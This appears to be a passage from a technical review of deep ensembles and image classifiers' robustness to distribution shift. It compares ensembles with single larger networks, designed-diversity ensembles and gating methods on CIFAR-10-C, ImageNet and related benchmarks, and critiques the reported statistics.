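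Abe and colleagues back up the plots with regressions, but the CIFAR-10 ones are hard to interpret. For CINIC-10 they report a slope of 0.029 for 54 single networks and 0.039 for 380 ensembles, and say the coefficients differ by 1% at most. They can only mean the absolute difference, since the second slope is about a third larger. The standard errors are large enough for chance to explain that difference. They also report an $R^2$ of 0.88 for the single networks, but in an ordinary regression on one variable, a t-statistic of 5.0 from 54 points implies about 0.33. Their table for CIFAR-10.1 repeats the CINIC-10 table exactly, presumably by mistake. The ImageNet regressions look sounder, with slopes of 0.105 for single networks and 0.101 for ensembles and an $R^2$ above 0.99 for both.

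#### Likelihood, Brier score and calibration

Much of the evidence for ensembles concerns predicted probabilities rather than accuracy, so Abe and colleagues also plotted each classifier's NLL on clean images against its NLL on shifted ones, and did the same for the Brier score. The NLL trend was less linear than the accuracy trend, but they could see no difference between ensembles and single networks on either score.

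Calibration was more awkward. A single network's expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images turned out to predict little about its ECE on shifted ones, so there was no trend for an ensemble to exceed. They switched to a related measure that squares the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

$$\text{rESCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{S} \frac{|B_b|}{N} \big( \text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b) \big)^2}$$

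Calibration scores on clean CIFAR-10 images correlated with scores on the shifted CINIC-10 images, and ensembles were no better calibrated on CINIC-10 than single networks with similar clean scores. On ImageNet, the networks split by architecture into two groups, one well calibrated under shift and one poorly calibrated.

On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had somewhat lower ECE than single networks with similar clean ECE. The effect didn't appear on the other two pairs of datasets, but the case against ensembles is weakest on calibration, where Ovadia and colleagues also found one of the ensemble's clearest advantages on badly corrupted images.

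#### Mixed and implicit ensembles

Four copies of one architecture might simply be too similar to gain effective robustness. To check this, Abe and colleagues sorted the existing networks into bins by clean accuracy and drew four at random from each bin. The resulting ensembles mixed architectures and training methods, but their members were about equally accurate. They fell on the same line as the others. (Selecting or training members to disagree is a different matter, and the same group studied it in 2023.)

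Implicit ensembles also fell on the line, though the sample was small. For CIFAR-10 it consisted of three networks with Monte Carlo dropout and three with MIMO, which trains one network to classify several images at once and then gives it several copies of the same image at test time.

### When the members disagree

A popular explanation for the success of ensembles is that their members agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement would then warn of a shift that a single network couldn't detect. Abe and colleagues tested this by separating the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as

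$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For an ensemble,

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} U\big(p^{(i)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\| p^{(i)} - \bar p \big\|^2$$

The first term is the members' average uncertainty and the second is the variance of their predictions. If two members are each 90% confident in opposite answers, each has an uncertainty of $1 - 0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.18$ and the variance is 0.32, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50. Two members that both give 50% to each class also produce an ensemble uncertainty of 0.50, but with no variance.

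If disagreement were a separate warning sign, it would be higher on shifted images even when the members' own uncertainty was the same. In tests of ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, the members disagreed more on shifted images overall. But most of the difference disappeared when the comparison was between clean and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure. The remaining increase in variance was around 1% in the main examples, and a few per cent or not statistically significant in most other cases.

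Total disagreement among the networks rises on shifted test sets because those sets contain more images on which the individual networks are uncertain. A single network's uncertainty about an image is a good indication of how much the ensemble's members would disagree about it.

This isn't true of every method that averages predictions. They fitted a Gaussian process, which allows exact Bayesian averaging, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even after they controlled for the noise in the observations. The variance of a deep ensemble doesn't seem to indicate a lack of data in this way.

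Abe and colleagues found exceptions, and they single out one on CIFAR-10-C. With Gaussian noise at severity 5, the members of a DenseNet-169 ensemble disagreed considerably more than expected from their own uncertainty. They discount such cases as sporadic and inconsistent across models. They also note that their results were less consistent on synthetic corruptions than on new photographs, and they prioritize the photographs. That is reasonable for a study of natural shifts, but it makes their result less certain for the noise and blur of CIFAR-10-C.

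Averaging is just as useful given this result. It still lowers the Brier score by exactly the variance among the networks' predictions, whether or not that variance could have been predicted from a single network. But the result weakens the idea that disagreement carries information about shift that no single network has.

### The same images improve

An ensemble and a single larger network could have the same accuracy and still correct different mistakes, so Abe and colleagues compared them image by image. They calculated how much each image's Brier score improved when they replaced one ResNet-18 with an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, and how much it improved when they replaced it with a single WideResNet-18-4. The ensemble and the wide network had almost the same average Brier score, about 0.084 on clean images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

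Images that benefited from averaging mostly benefited from the extra width too. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on clean images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. An ensemble of VGG-11s gave a similar result on CINIC-10. Abe and colleagues conclude that the variance of an ensemble's predictions estimates the gain from a larger model.

Some of this correlation comes from the method. Both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18, so an image on which that network happened to do badly will tend to show a gain from either change. If the three scores for an image were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would still be 0.5. Abe and colleagues allowed for this by comparing two single networks, and two ensembles, of similar performance. They found no statistically significant difference between those patterns and the one for an ensemble and a wide network. The ensemble's improvements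 were therefore not noticeably unusual, though this doesn't prove that the patterns are identical.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, reply that, despite the correlation, ensembling and enlarging a network work by different mechanisms. They trained 100 copies of each of ten networks on each of three datasets. Copies of the same network made different predictions on individual images, but their probabilities for the true class had nearly the same distribution over the whole test set. Wang and Wang call this distributional equivalence and use it to explain how an ensemble can beat its best member.

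In an example with two images, one member gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the first image and 0.3 on the second, and the other member does the reverse. Both have an average Brier score of 0.50. The ensemble gives the true class 0.6 on both images and scores 0.32, which is better than either member's average, although a different member does better than the ensemble on each image.

Wang and Wang present this as an alternative to the usual inequality, which they dismiss because it compares the ensemble only with the average member. But if all the members have the same score over the test set, the average member's score is also the best member's, and the inequality then gives the result they want for the Brier score. Their account adds a good reason to compare the ensemble with the average member.

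Even if the mechanisms differ, the two methods could still have the same accuracy on shifted images at a given clean accuracy. Testing this requires shifted images, but Wang and Wang used the ordinary test sets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

### Why width might do the work of averaging

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give a mathematical reason to expect ensembles and wide networks to behave alike. (Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on the 2022 paper.) They study random-feature regressors, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns:

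$$h(x) = \frac{\theta_1 f_1(x) + \theta_2 f_2(x) + \dots + \theta_D f_D(x)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Random draws fix the features $f_1, \dots, f_D$, and training sets only their weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_D$. When the number of features $D$ exceeds the number of training examples, the model can fit the training data exactly. Dern and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction at every point as one infinitely wide model. It follows that the variance of the members at a point $x$ is

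$$\text{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(x) - h_\infty(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $h_\infty$ is the infinitely wide model. In words, the variance is the expected squared change in the prediction on moving to unlimited width, which is close to what the image-by-image comparison suggested.

Finite models behave similarly. The variance of a model with $D$ features is roughly proportional to $1/D$, so giving a single model $M$ times as many features divides the variance by about $M$, as averaging $M$ models does. Because the ensemble and the larger model agree at each point, the argument applies to any test data, shifted or not.

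Carter and colleagues suspect that separately trained networks learn to rely on different cues. Random-feature models can't do this because their features don't depend on the training images, and this difference may matter for image classifiers. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that these models can't fully explain neural networks. They also tested small three-layer networks on house prices, where an ensemble and a single network with the same total number of parameters had nearly the same error, but predicting house prices is very different from classifying corrupted images.

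Two related papers give some support to this view. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that one optimally tuned model does at least as well as any ensemble with the same total number of features. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network may already act as an ensemble of smaller ones. This would explain why separately trained copies disagree less when the networks are larger.

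### What the argument needs

The first requirement is a tight relation between clean and shifted accuracy among single networks. The relation is very tight for the new photographs in these tests, but Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some corruptions, notably Gaussian noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy training labels combined with irrelevant features can break the relation or reverse it, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse under shift.

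Hidayat's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, has an example where this comparison fails. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on CIFAR-10 photographs so that the background gave away the digit in training, then reassigned the backgrounds at test time. With eight backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight small networks raised shifted accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. Clean accuracy was high throughout, but two larger single networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6% on the same shifted test. Clean accuracy therefore didn't determine shifted accuracy even among single networks, so there was no clear line against which to measure the ensemble's apparent gain in effective robustness. In another setting, with sixteen backgrounds per digit, one larger network beat a two-member ensemble of about the same total size by 25.4 points.

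The models should also have similar training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) warns that a single clean test set can be misleading when the training data differs. Results for ensembles whose members have similar accuracy may not carry over to other combinations. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022), Kumar, Ma and colleagues calibrated a standard model and one trained for robustness on clean data, then combined them. The ensemble had high clean and shifted accuracy on eleven natural shifts.

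Many favourable results for ensembles don't address the argument, because they don't compare the ensemble with a single model of equal clean accuracy. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), for instance, found that ensembles of convolutional networks were much more accurate and better calibrated under realistic shifts than Bayesian methods that explore a single solution. That is a good reason to choose an ensemble over those methods, but a more accurate single network might have done as well. The same study found no benefit from ensembles when fine-tuning large transformers.

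Finally, this case depends on being able to train a single network as accurate as the ensemble. This is often possible. In *Plex* (2022), a study of large pretrained models, each step up in size took about four times as much computation, and the larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. But recent work on language models suggests that when training data are limited, enlarging one model can stop helping sooner than ensembling does. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that with a fixed dataset, the loss of a single model would level off at 3.43 however large it became, while the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would level off at 3.34. An ensemble of three such models already beat the single model's estimated limit.

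*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that most ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total parameters or training compute, although the gap generally narrowed with scale. Neither study tested shifted images, but together they suggest that it is safer to assume a single model can match an ensemble when data are plentiful.

Abe and colleagues concede that training a single model to match an ensemble isn't always easy. They still recommend ensembling as a simple and reliable, if potentially computationally demanding, way to improve a network on both clean and shifted data. When a matching single model is available, they would choose between the two on practical grounds, such as limits on parameters and computation. They advise against assuming that an ensemble has solved its members' robustness problems, or relying on disagreement among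 members to measure uncertainty when there are no labels to check it against.

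## The case for members that differ by design

The members of a deep ensemble learn from the same images and differ only by chance. If they all depend on fine detail that noise destroys, they will all fail on noisy images, and averaging won't help much. Some researchers therefore try to make the members fail on different kinds of damage by showing each member a different version of the image, training the members on different damage, or mixing architectures.

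The Brier score shows what such a design has to achieve. Averaging networks of one kind can remove only the variance between random seeds, and leaves the error of the average network of that kind. Suppose half of a large ensemble is of kind A and half of kind B, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average predictions of the two halves on an image. By the same identity as before,

$$\Big\| \frac{a+b}{2} - y \Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{2}\|a-y\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\|b-y\|^2 - \frac{1}{4}\|a-b\|^2$$

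If B is the weaker kind, adding it improves on A alone only when the gap between their Brier scores is less than $\frac{1}{2}\|a-b\|^2$. A weaker kind of member can therefore help, but only if its predictions differ enough from A's to offset its extra errors.

In a two-class example with one noisy image and one low-contrast image, members of kind A give the true class a probability of 0.2 on the noisy image and 0.9 on the low-contrast one, and members of kind B do the reverse. Either kind alone has an average Brier score of 0.65. Averaging their probabilities gives the true class 0.55 on both images, which lowers the score to 0.405. A rule that picked the better kind for each image would score 0.02, which is why some ensembles choose among their members instead of averaging all of them.

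### Different versions of the same image

Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, gave each network its own version of the image. In their main experiments, one network received the original colours and the others received edge maps or greyscale, embossed, blurred, sharpened or wavelet versions. Simple image-processing code produces all of these, so the method needs no extra labels. A network that receives only blurred images should lose little accuracy under fine-grained noise, because blurring removes most of it. An edge map changes little when the whole image gets brighter.

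For classification, they trained eight ResNet-50s on clean ImageNet images and averaged the models' probabilities, as in a deep ensemble of the same size. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Clean error | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-50 | 24.37% | 76.21% |
| Deep ensemble | 21.50% | 70.43% |
| Cross-domain ensemble | 21.61% | 67.85% |

This is close to the comparison the sceptics in the previous section ask for. The two ensembles have almost the same clean error, yet the cross-domain one is 2.58 points better on corrupted images, so clean accuracy can't explain the difference. Ordinary averaging still accounts for most of the improvement over a single network, 5.78 of the 8.36 points. Yeo and colleagues report similar conclusions for CIFAR-10-C.

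Most of their evidence on why this works comes from other tasks, such as estimating depth or the orientation of surfaces in photographs of rooms. There, each network also predicted the size of its own error, $\sigma_i$, and the ensemble weighted the networks' outputs $z_i$ accordingly:

$$\hat z = \frac{\sum_i z_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1 / \sigma_i^2}$$

A network that predicts an error twice as large as another's gets a quarter of the weight. This only works if a network's predicted error rises when its actual error does, and networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar images. Yeo and colleagues therefore trained the error estimates further on images with Gaussian noise and blur, and left those two corruptions out of the test.

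The most helpful filter depended on the type of corruption. For example, the blurred version helped most against noise, and the sharpened version against changes in contrast. A single network that received all the filtered versions at once did worse than the cross-domain ensemble, so the extra inputs alone don't explain the result. Deep ensembles given the same additional training also did worse than the cross-domain ensemble. Even without the weighting, averaging the cross-domain networks beat a deep ensemble, whose gains levelled off sooner as the number of networks grew.

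### Different training for each member

Changing what the members see in training is simpler, since every member can then take the original image at test time. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, tried this with four-member BatchEnsembles, whose members share nearly all their weights. They trained each member with a different strength of the same alteration: AugMix, small adversarial changes to the pixels, or stochastic depth, which randomly skips some of the network's layers.

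The control ensembles used the same alterations without assigning a different strength to each member. For the adversarial changes, Stickland and Murray shuffled the four strengths among the members before every update, so each member eventually saw all of them. These are the results on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent:

| Alteration | Error, different strengths | Error, control | ECE, different strengths | ECE, control |
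|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 11.6 | 11.4 | 4.30 | 4.39 |
| Adversarial changes | 26.2 | 26.5 | 13.2 | 14.3 |
| Stochastic depth | 26.3 | 26.0 | 14.2 | 15.6 |

Calibration improved in all three cases, though barely with AugMix. Accuracy hardly changed, and fell slightly in two of the three. The choice of augmentation mattered far more. A BatchEnsemble without any of these augmentations had an error of 27.0%, and AugMix cut that by more than half whether or not the members differed.

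This is a fairly weak test of designed diversity because the members share most of their weights, and a member trained on mild distortions probably differs little from one trained on stronger distortions of the same kind. Members trained on quite different kinds of distortion should differ more.

### A worked case: pruned networks with a gate

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, built an ensemble whose members differ by design, and it set a record on CIFAR-10-C at the time. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the ensemble at 92.78% corrupted accuracy and a single member at 90.94%. The 1.84-point gain is about as large as that of an ordinary deep ensemble, but the single member's accuracy is already much higher. The gain could come from averaging, from choosing members to suit the test images, or from some members' training data.

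The members are pruned networks, with most of their weights deleted. In the version that did best, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a WideResNet-18-2 (an 18-layer network of double width), deleted the smallest 20% of its weights, restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained again. About thirteen rounds of this leave 5% of the weights.

Pruning seems to help by itself. With AugMix, the full network reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10-C and the pruned one 90.8%. But each round of pruning also adds training. Thirteen rounds amount to roughly 2,100 epochs by the paper's formula, compared with 160 for the full network, so the extra training may explain some of the gain.

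The researchers trained half of the ensemble's members with AugMix. For the other half, they added Gaussian noise to each training image with probability one half. Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage using in training.

#### How the gate chooses

The ungated version of the ensemble averages all members' probabilities. The gated version first uses the test images' frequency content to select the half of the members that suits them, then averages only that half. Any image is a sum of waves, with broad shapes in the low frequencies and fine detail in the high ones. Noise adds power at high frequencies, and most blurs remove it.

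For each image, the gate computes the power at each frequency, averaged over all directions, and takes the reciprocal of each value. Natural images have little power at high frequencies, so the reciprocal gives these frequencies more weight. Diffenderfer and colleagues chose this weighting because the two augmentations were easiest to tell apart at high frequencies. The gate then scales the resulting vector to length 1 to give $u(x)$.

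Before testing, the researchers computed $u$ for 5,000 AugMix-altered training images and for 5,000 noisy ones. At test time, images $t_1, \dots, t_{100}$ arrive in a batch, and the gate measures how far their average is from the nearest training image with augmentation $k$:

$$d_k = \min_{1 \le i \le 5000} \Big\| u\big(x_i^{(k)}\big) - \frac{1}{100} \sum_{j=1}^{100} u(t_j) \Big\|$$

The gate picks the augmentation with the smaller distance. It uses no labels, and it doesn't need the members' predictions, so half of the networks never have to run.

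The gate uses information that an ordinary classifier lacks, because it processes 100 test images before classifying any of them. CIFAR-10-C makes this information easy to use, because all the images in a batch taken in file order have the same corruption. A single noisy image among 99 clean ones would barely change the batch average, so the gate would treat it like the others.

#### Where the two points come from

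The paper compares gated and ungated ensembles of the same networks. With WideResNets that had 95% of their weights removed, a single member trained with AugMix reached 90.8% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and a single noise-trained member reached 87.0%.

| Members | Ungated | Gated | Networks averaged when gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.8% | 91.8% | 1 |
| 4 | 92.4% | 92.5% | 2 |
| 6 | 92.7% | 92.75% | 3 |

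The gated pair runs one network on each batch and never averages, so its one-point advantage over the AugMix member comes entirely from switching to the noise-trained network when that looks better. Going from two to six gated members leaves the gate's choices the same but averages three similar networks instead of using one, which adds another 0.95 points. In this breakdown, selection and averaging each contribute about half of the gain.

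But the gate adds little accuracy once the ensemble has enough members. Six ungated networks come within 0.05 points of six gated ones, so the ensemble would have come close to the record without using batches of test images. The gate's remaining advantage is that it halves the number of networks that have to run.

Diffenderfer and colleagues report that gating improves two-member ensembles by one to two points on average, but their ungated pairs look odd because they score almost exactly what one member would score alone. In a ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights removed, the AugMix member scored 78.5% on Gaussian noise, the noise-trained member 91.7%, and their supposed average 77.9%. Under contrast changes, the same three scores were 92.1%, 68.8% and 91.9%. The pair follows the AugMix member even where that member is much worse. Pairs made with a different pruning method, edge-popup, follow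 the noise-trained member. Either one network's probabilities outweigh the other's, or these pairs weren't really averages. Comparing the gated pairs with a single AugMix member is therefore a safer way to measure what selection adds.

The noise training matters a lot. The next table shows the accuracy of two unpruned ResNet-18s on each corruption and the share of images the gate sent to noise-trained members.

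| Corruption | AugMix network | Noise-trained network | Sent to noise-trained members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 81.7% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Shot noise | 85.9% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| Impulse noise | 86.7% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 94.3% | 85.8% | 11% |
| Glass blur | 80.8% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 92.4% | 80.9% | 0% |
| Zoom blur | 93.2% | 84.9% | 3.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 86.4% | 0% |
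| Frost | 89.7% | 88.3% | 61.4% |
| Fog | 92.2% | 81.9% | 0% |
| Brightness | 94.7% | 92.3% | 0.2% |
| Contrast | 91.0% | 70.6% | 0% |
| Elastic | 90.5% | 86.6% | 1.8% |
| Pixelation | 88.7% | 88.1% | 0.4% |
| JPEG | 87.7% | 89.9% | 0% |

The gate usually picks the better network. Its clearest mistakes are on frost, where it mostly picks the worse one, and on JPEG compression, where it never picks the better one.

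If each network's accuracy on a corruption doesn't depend on which batches it receives, the gate beats the AugMix network by an estimated 1.0 point or so overall, the same as the gain in the pruned pair. The three noise corruptions contribute 1.1 points, more than half of it from Gaussian noise, while the other twelve corruptions (blur, weather and digital damage) together subtract 0.1. So selection helps here because some of the members were trained on a test corruption that resembles two others.

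Averaging spreads the benefit across more corruptions. Six ungated ResNet-18s with 80% of their weights removed beat a single AugMix member by 10.3 points on Gaussian noise, 6.5 on shot noise and 3.0 on impulse noise. These three gains make up about two-thirds of the ensemble's total advantage. The ensemble also gained 3.4 points on JPEG compression, where its 92.1% accuracy was higher than either kind of member reached alone. It lost 1.6 points on contrast and 0.9 on fog because half of the votes came from networks that handle those corruptions badly.

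The missing experiment is an ensemble whose six members are all trained with AugMix. It would show how much of the 92.7% depends on the noise-trained half. Judging by the gain from averaging three similar networks, it might score a little under 92%, so noise training would account for roughly one point. This estimate is rough, but the leaderboard's 1.84 points clearly shouldn't all be credited to ensembling.

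Diffenderfer and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the gate. They define robustness as the size of the smallest change to a corrupted image that would make the classifier wrong, averaged over images. They prove that robustness drops between augmented training images and corrupted test images by at most the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. This distance measures how much one set must change to become the other. A gate that picks the closest augmentation minimizes this upper limit.

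The paper concludes that a suitable gate is provably better than a single classifier. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because lowering the limit on the loss of robustness doesn't guarantee a lower loss. The gate also ignores any differences in how robust the networks were on their own training images.

### When disagreement costs more than it gains

The strongest evidence against designing for diversity comes from Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, a follow-up by much of the group that wrote the 2022 paper. They trained 574 ensembles, some with a reward for disagreement and some with a penalty. One version of their training loss, slightly rearranged, is

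$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} + \gamma \big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}} \big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}$ is the members' average loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of their averaged prediction. The difference in brackets is the gain from averaging, which serves here as the measure of diversity. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives an ordinary deep ensemble. A negative $\gamma$ rewards disagreement and a positive one penalises it. They also tried three other measures of diversity, and used four datasets and six architectures.

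The effect of rewarding or penalising disagreement depended on the size of the networks. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as the eight-layer ResNet-8. With larger networks, including ResNet-18, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. Penalising disagreement hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did as well or better with the penalty.

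The pattern was the same on ImageNet. An ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.49% accuracy. With $\gamma = -0.9$, where nine-tenths of the loss depends only on the averaged prediction, accuracy fell to 70.16%. With a mild penalty on disagreement, accuracy was 71.37%.

Abe and colleagues explain this by noting that large networks give the right answer with high confidence on most images. If four members each give the true class a probability of 0.99, they can only disagree more if at least one gives it a lower probability, which makes the average worse. Training can't limit a reward for disagreement to the images that the ensemble would get wrong, where it would be harmless.

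Abe and colleagues checked this by examining the test images where the reward had caused the most disagreement. An ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. Small networks have more wrong or uncertain predictions to improve, so the trade can be worthwhile for them. Consistent with this, large networks could benefit from the reward when they predicted unbounded numbers, because one member's overestimate can then cancel another's underestimate.

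#### Mixed architectures

Combining different architectures that perform equally well can add variety to an ensemble without training its members to disagree. Abe and colleagues formed 1,050 such ensembles for CIFAR-10, each with four networks of similar performance drawn from a pool of 31 architectures. They compared these with 22 ensembles whose members shared an architecture.

When average member performance was the same, the mixed ensembles scored slightly better on both ordinary test images and CINIC-10. A similar comparison on ImageNet and ImageNet-C gave the same result. These scores measure the quality of the predicted probabilities, so they don't contradict the 2022 result that mixed ensembles lie on the same accuracy line as single networks.

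The best ensembles overall had the best members, and these members made very similar predictions. Picking the most diverse set from a pool of trained networks would produce a worse ensemble than picking the strongest networks. Among random forests, however, the most diverse forest was the best. There is good reason to be wary of choosing members by diversity score, since a set of networks can score well because some of them are bad.

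#### How far the objection reaches

Designers of diverse ensembles can reasonably reply that the 2023 experiments reward disagreement for its own sake, which gives the members no new information about damaged images. This objection does not apply to filtering the inputs or training half of the members on noise. The noise-trained ResNet-18 is 9.6 points better than the AugMix one on Gaussian noise, and that kind of disagreement is clearly useful. Abe and colleagues accept part of this argument. Their review of earlier methods lists gains for ensembles whose members differ in training method or training data, although they attribute those gains partly to the additional data. Kumar and colleagues also combine members with different strengths, using a standard model and a robust one.

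The explanation based on confident, correct predictions is also less convincing for badly corrupted images, because large networks often misclassify them, leaving many errors that disagreement could correct. Abe and colleagues tested their rewards and penalties under shift on CIFAR-10.1, a much milder change, and found the same pattern as on ordinary images. Severe noise or blur could give a different result, but it might not, because networks trained on clean images have no way to learn to disagree only on corrupted ones.

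The evidence seems to show that members that differ by design are useful when each handles some kind of corruption better than the others do, which is a narrower claim than that diversity helps. These different strengths also make the members disagree, but disagreement is a poor target in itself.

### Members that prepare for different amounts of shift

More recently, in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) tried to get useful differences between members without choosing any particular corruption. They train each member for a different assumed gap between training and test data. Distributionally robust optimisation means minimising the loss on the worst plausible reweighting of the training data instead of the average loss. No image's weight may exceed $1/\delta$ times its normal value, so the worst case puts all the weight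 on the fraction $\delta$ of images with the highest loss.

In practice, each member learns only from the hardest images in every batch. For member $i$ of $M$, the fraction is

$$\delta_i = \delta_G + \frac{i-1}{M-1}\,(1-\delta_G)$$

With $\delta_G = 0.5$, five members learn from the hardest 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of each batch. The last one is an ordinary network. The hope is that hard images resemble the unusual cases that become common when the data change.

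The ensemble is "credal" because it outputs a set of possible probabilities. If the members give cat probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the interval for cat is 0.6 to 0.9. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a prediction is, and Wang and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much the entropy can vary within those intervals. They use this uncertainty to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. In a test with twenty ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, an ordinary deep ensemble scored 90.6%. The new training raised this to 91.6%, and using the intervals raised it to 92.5%.

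Averaging the members' probabilities also gave higher clean accuracy, 96.37% against 95.69% for the deep ensemble, partly because training on hard images made the individual members more accurate. This fits Abe and colleagues' advice to look for better members rather than more varied ones.

In one check, Wang and colleagues raised $\delta_G$ from 0.5 to 0.9, so that all five members learned from at least 90% of each batch and differed much less by design. Detection scores stayed within half a point on all five sets of unfamiliar images. They take this as a sign that the method isn't sensitive to $\delta_G$. It also suggests that the differences between members contribute little, and that most of the benefit comes from the emphasis on hard images or from the intervals.

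The experiment on CIFAR-10-C used a pretrained ResNet-50 and tested whether the ensemble could tell corrupted images from clean ones. At all five severities, it did so better than two other ensembles that also used robust optimisation. However, an ensemble can detect that an image is corrupted without being any better at classifying it.

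## Whether one larger or cheaper model does as well on corrupted images

Running four networks takes about four times as much computation as running one, and that computation could instead go into a single network that is wider, deeper or better designed. Whether the single network does as well on corrupted images depends on which network the ensemble is compared with. An ensemble usually beats one of its own members. Comparing it with a single network of the same clean accuracy shows whether ensembling helps on corrupted images beyond its effect on clean accuracy, and comparing it with one that uses the same computation shows which is more accurate for that amount of computation. Studies that seem to disagree about ensembles have often made different comparisons.

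### Two findings about wider networks

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether their ten-network ensemble did well simply because it was bigger. They trained versions of their ResNet-20 with twice as many filters, both as an ordinary network and with Monte Carlo dropout. At medium to high corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that extra capacity alone probably didn't explain the ensemble's good calibration.

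Doubling the filters roughly quadruples a network's weights and computation, because each convolution connects all its input channels to all its output channels. The ensemble had ten times the weights of one network, so a single wide network would need about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as many filters to match it in weights and computation. The control therefore shows that a moderate increase in width didn't help, but it doesn't test a network as large as the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues also show the wider networks only in box plots, not in tables, so it's hard to tell how much the extra width improved clean accuracy. If it didn't improve clean accuracy, there was little reason to expect a gain on corrupted images.

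A larger network isn't always more accurate on clean images. *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026) compares a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, which has about twice as many parameters, after training each for 40 epochs. Both reached 86.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10-C, the ResNet-18 averaged 70.2% and the ResNet-50 69.0%, a difference of about one standard deviation across three runs.

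Dropout, the runner-up in many of Ovadia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, stores only one network, but they averaged 128 passes through it for each image, compared with ten for the ensemble. They found diminishing returns beyond five passes, so dropout with fewer passes might have done nearly as well.

Abe and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about larger networks, but they matched models by accuracy. Their WideResNet-18-4 matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18s on clean images and new photographs. If the 4 in its name means four times the usual width, it has about sixteen times the parameters of one ResNet-18, or four times those of the whole ensemble, so it probably took more computation to run. However, they cite earlier work in which single networks matched ensembles with a similar number of parameters.

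Abe and colleagues give little evidence on CIFAR-10-C. Their preprint refers to an appendix for accuracy trends on this benchmark, but that appendix shows only CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-C. The preprint's plots therefore don't show whether ensembles follow the single-network trend on CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C is a poor substitute because Miller and colleagues found that every corruption type gave a more linear trend there than on CIFAR-10-C, a difference they couldn't explain. The main text of Abe and colleagues' conference version also leaves most of the analysis of corrupted images to the appendix.

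### How well clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy

Effective robustness is only as reliable as the prediction of corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy that it is measured against. Miller and colleagues tested that prediction on the 19 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C, using hundreds of classifiers. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in corrupted accuracy that a straight-line fit to clean accuracy explains, with both accuracies on the probit scale.

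| Corruption | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0.990 |
| Brightness | 0.940 |
| Snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic transformation, spatter, saturation | above 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the images | 0.93 |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

The prediction works very well for fog. ResNets with 18 to 101 layers stayed on the line, as did networks trained less or on less data. But only six of the fifteen standard corruptions show a clear trend. Spatter and saturation also show one, though they are extra types. Miller and colleagues report that several corruptions show no linear trend.

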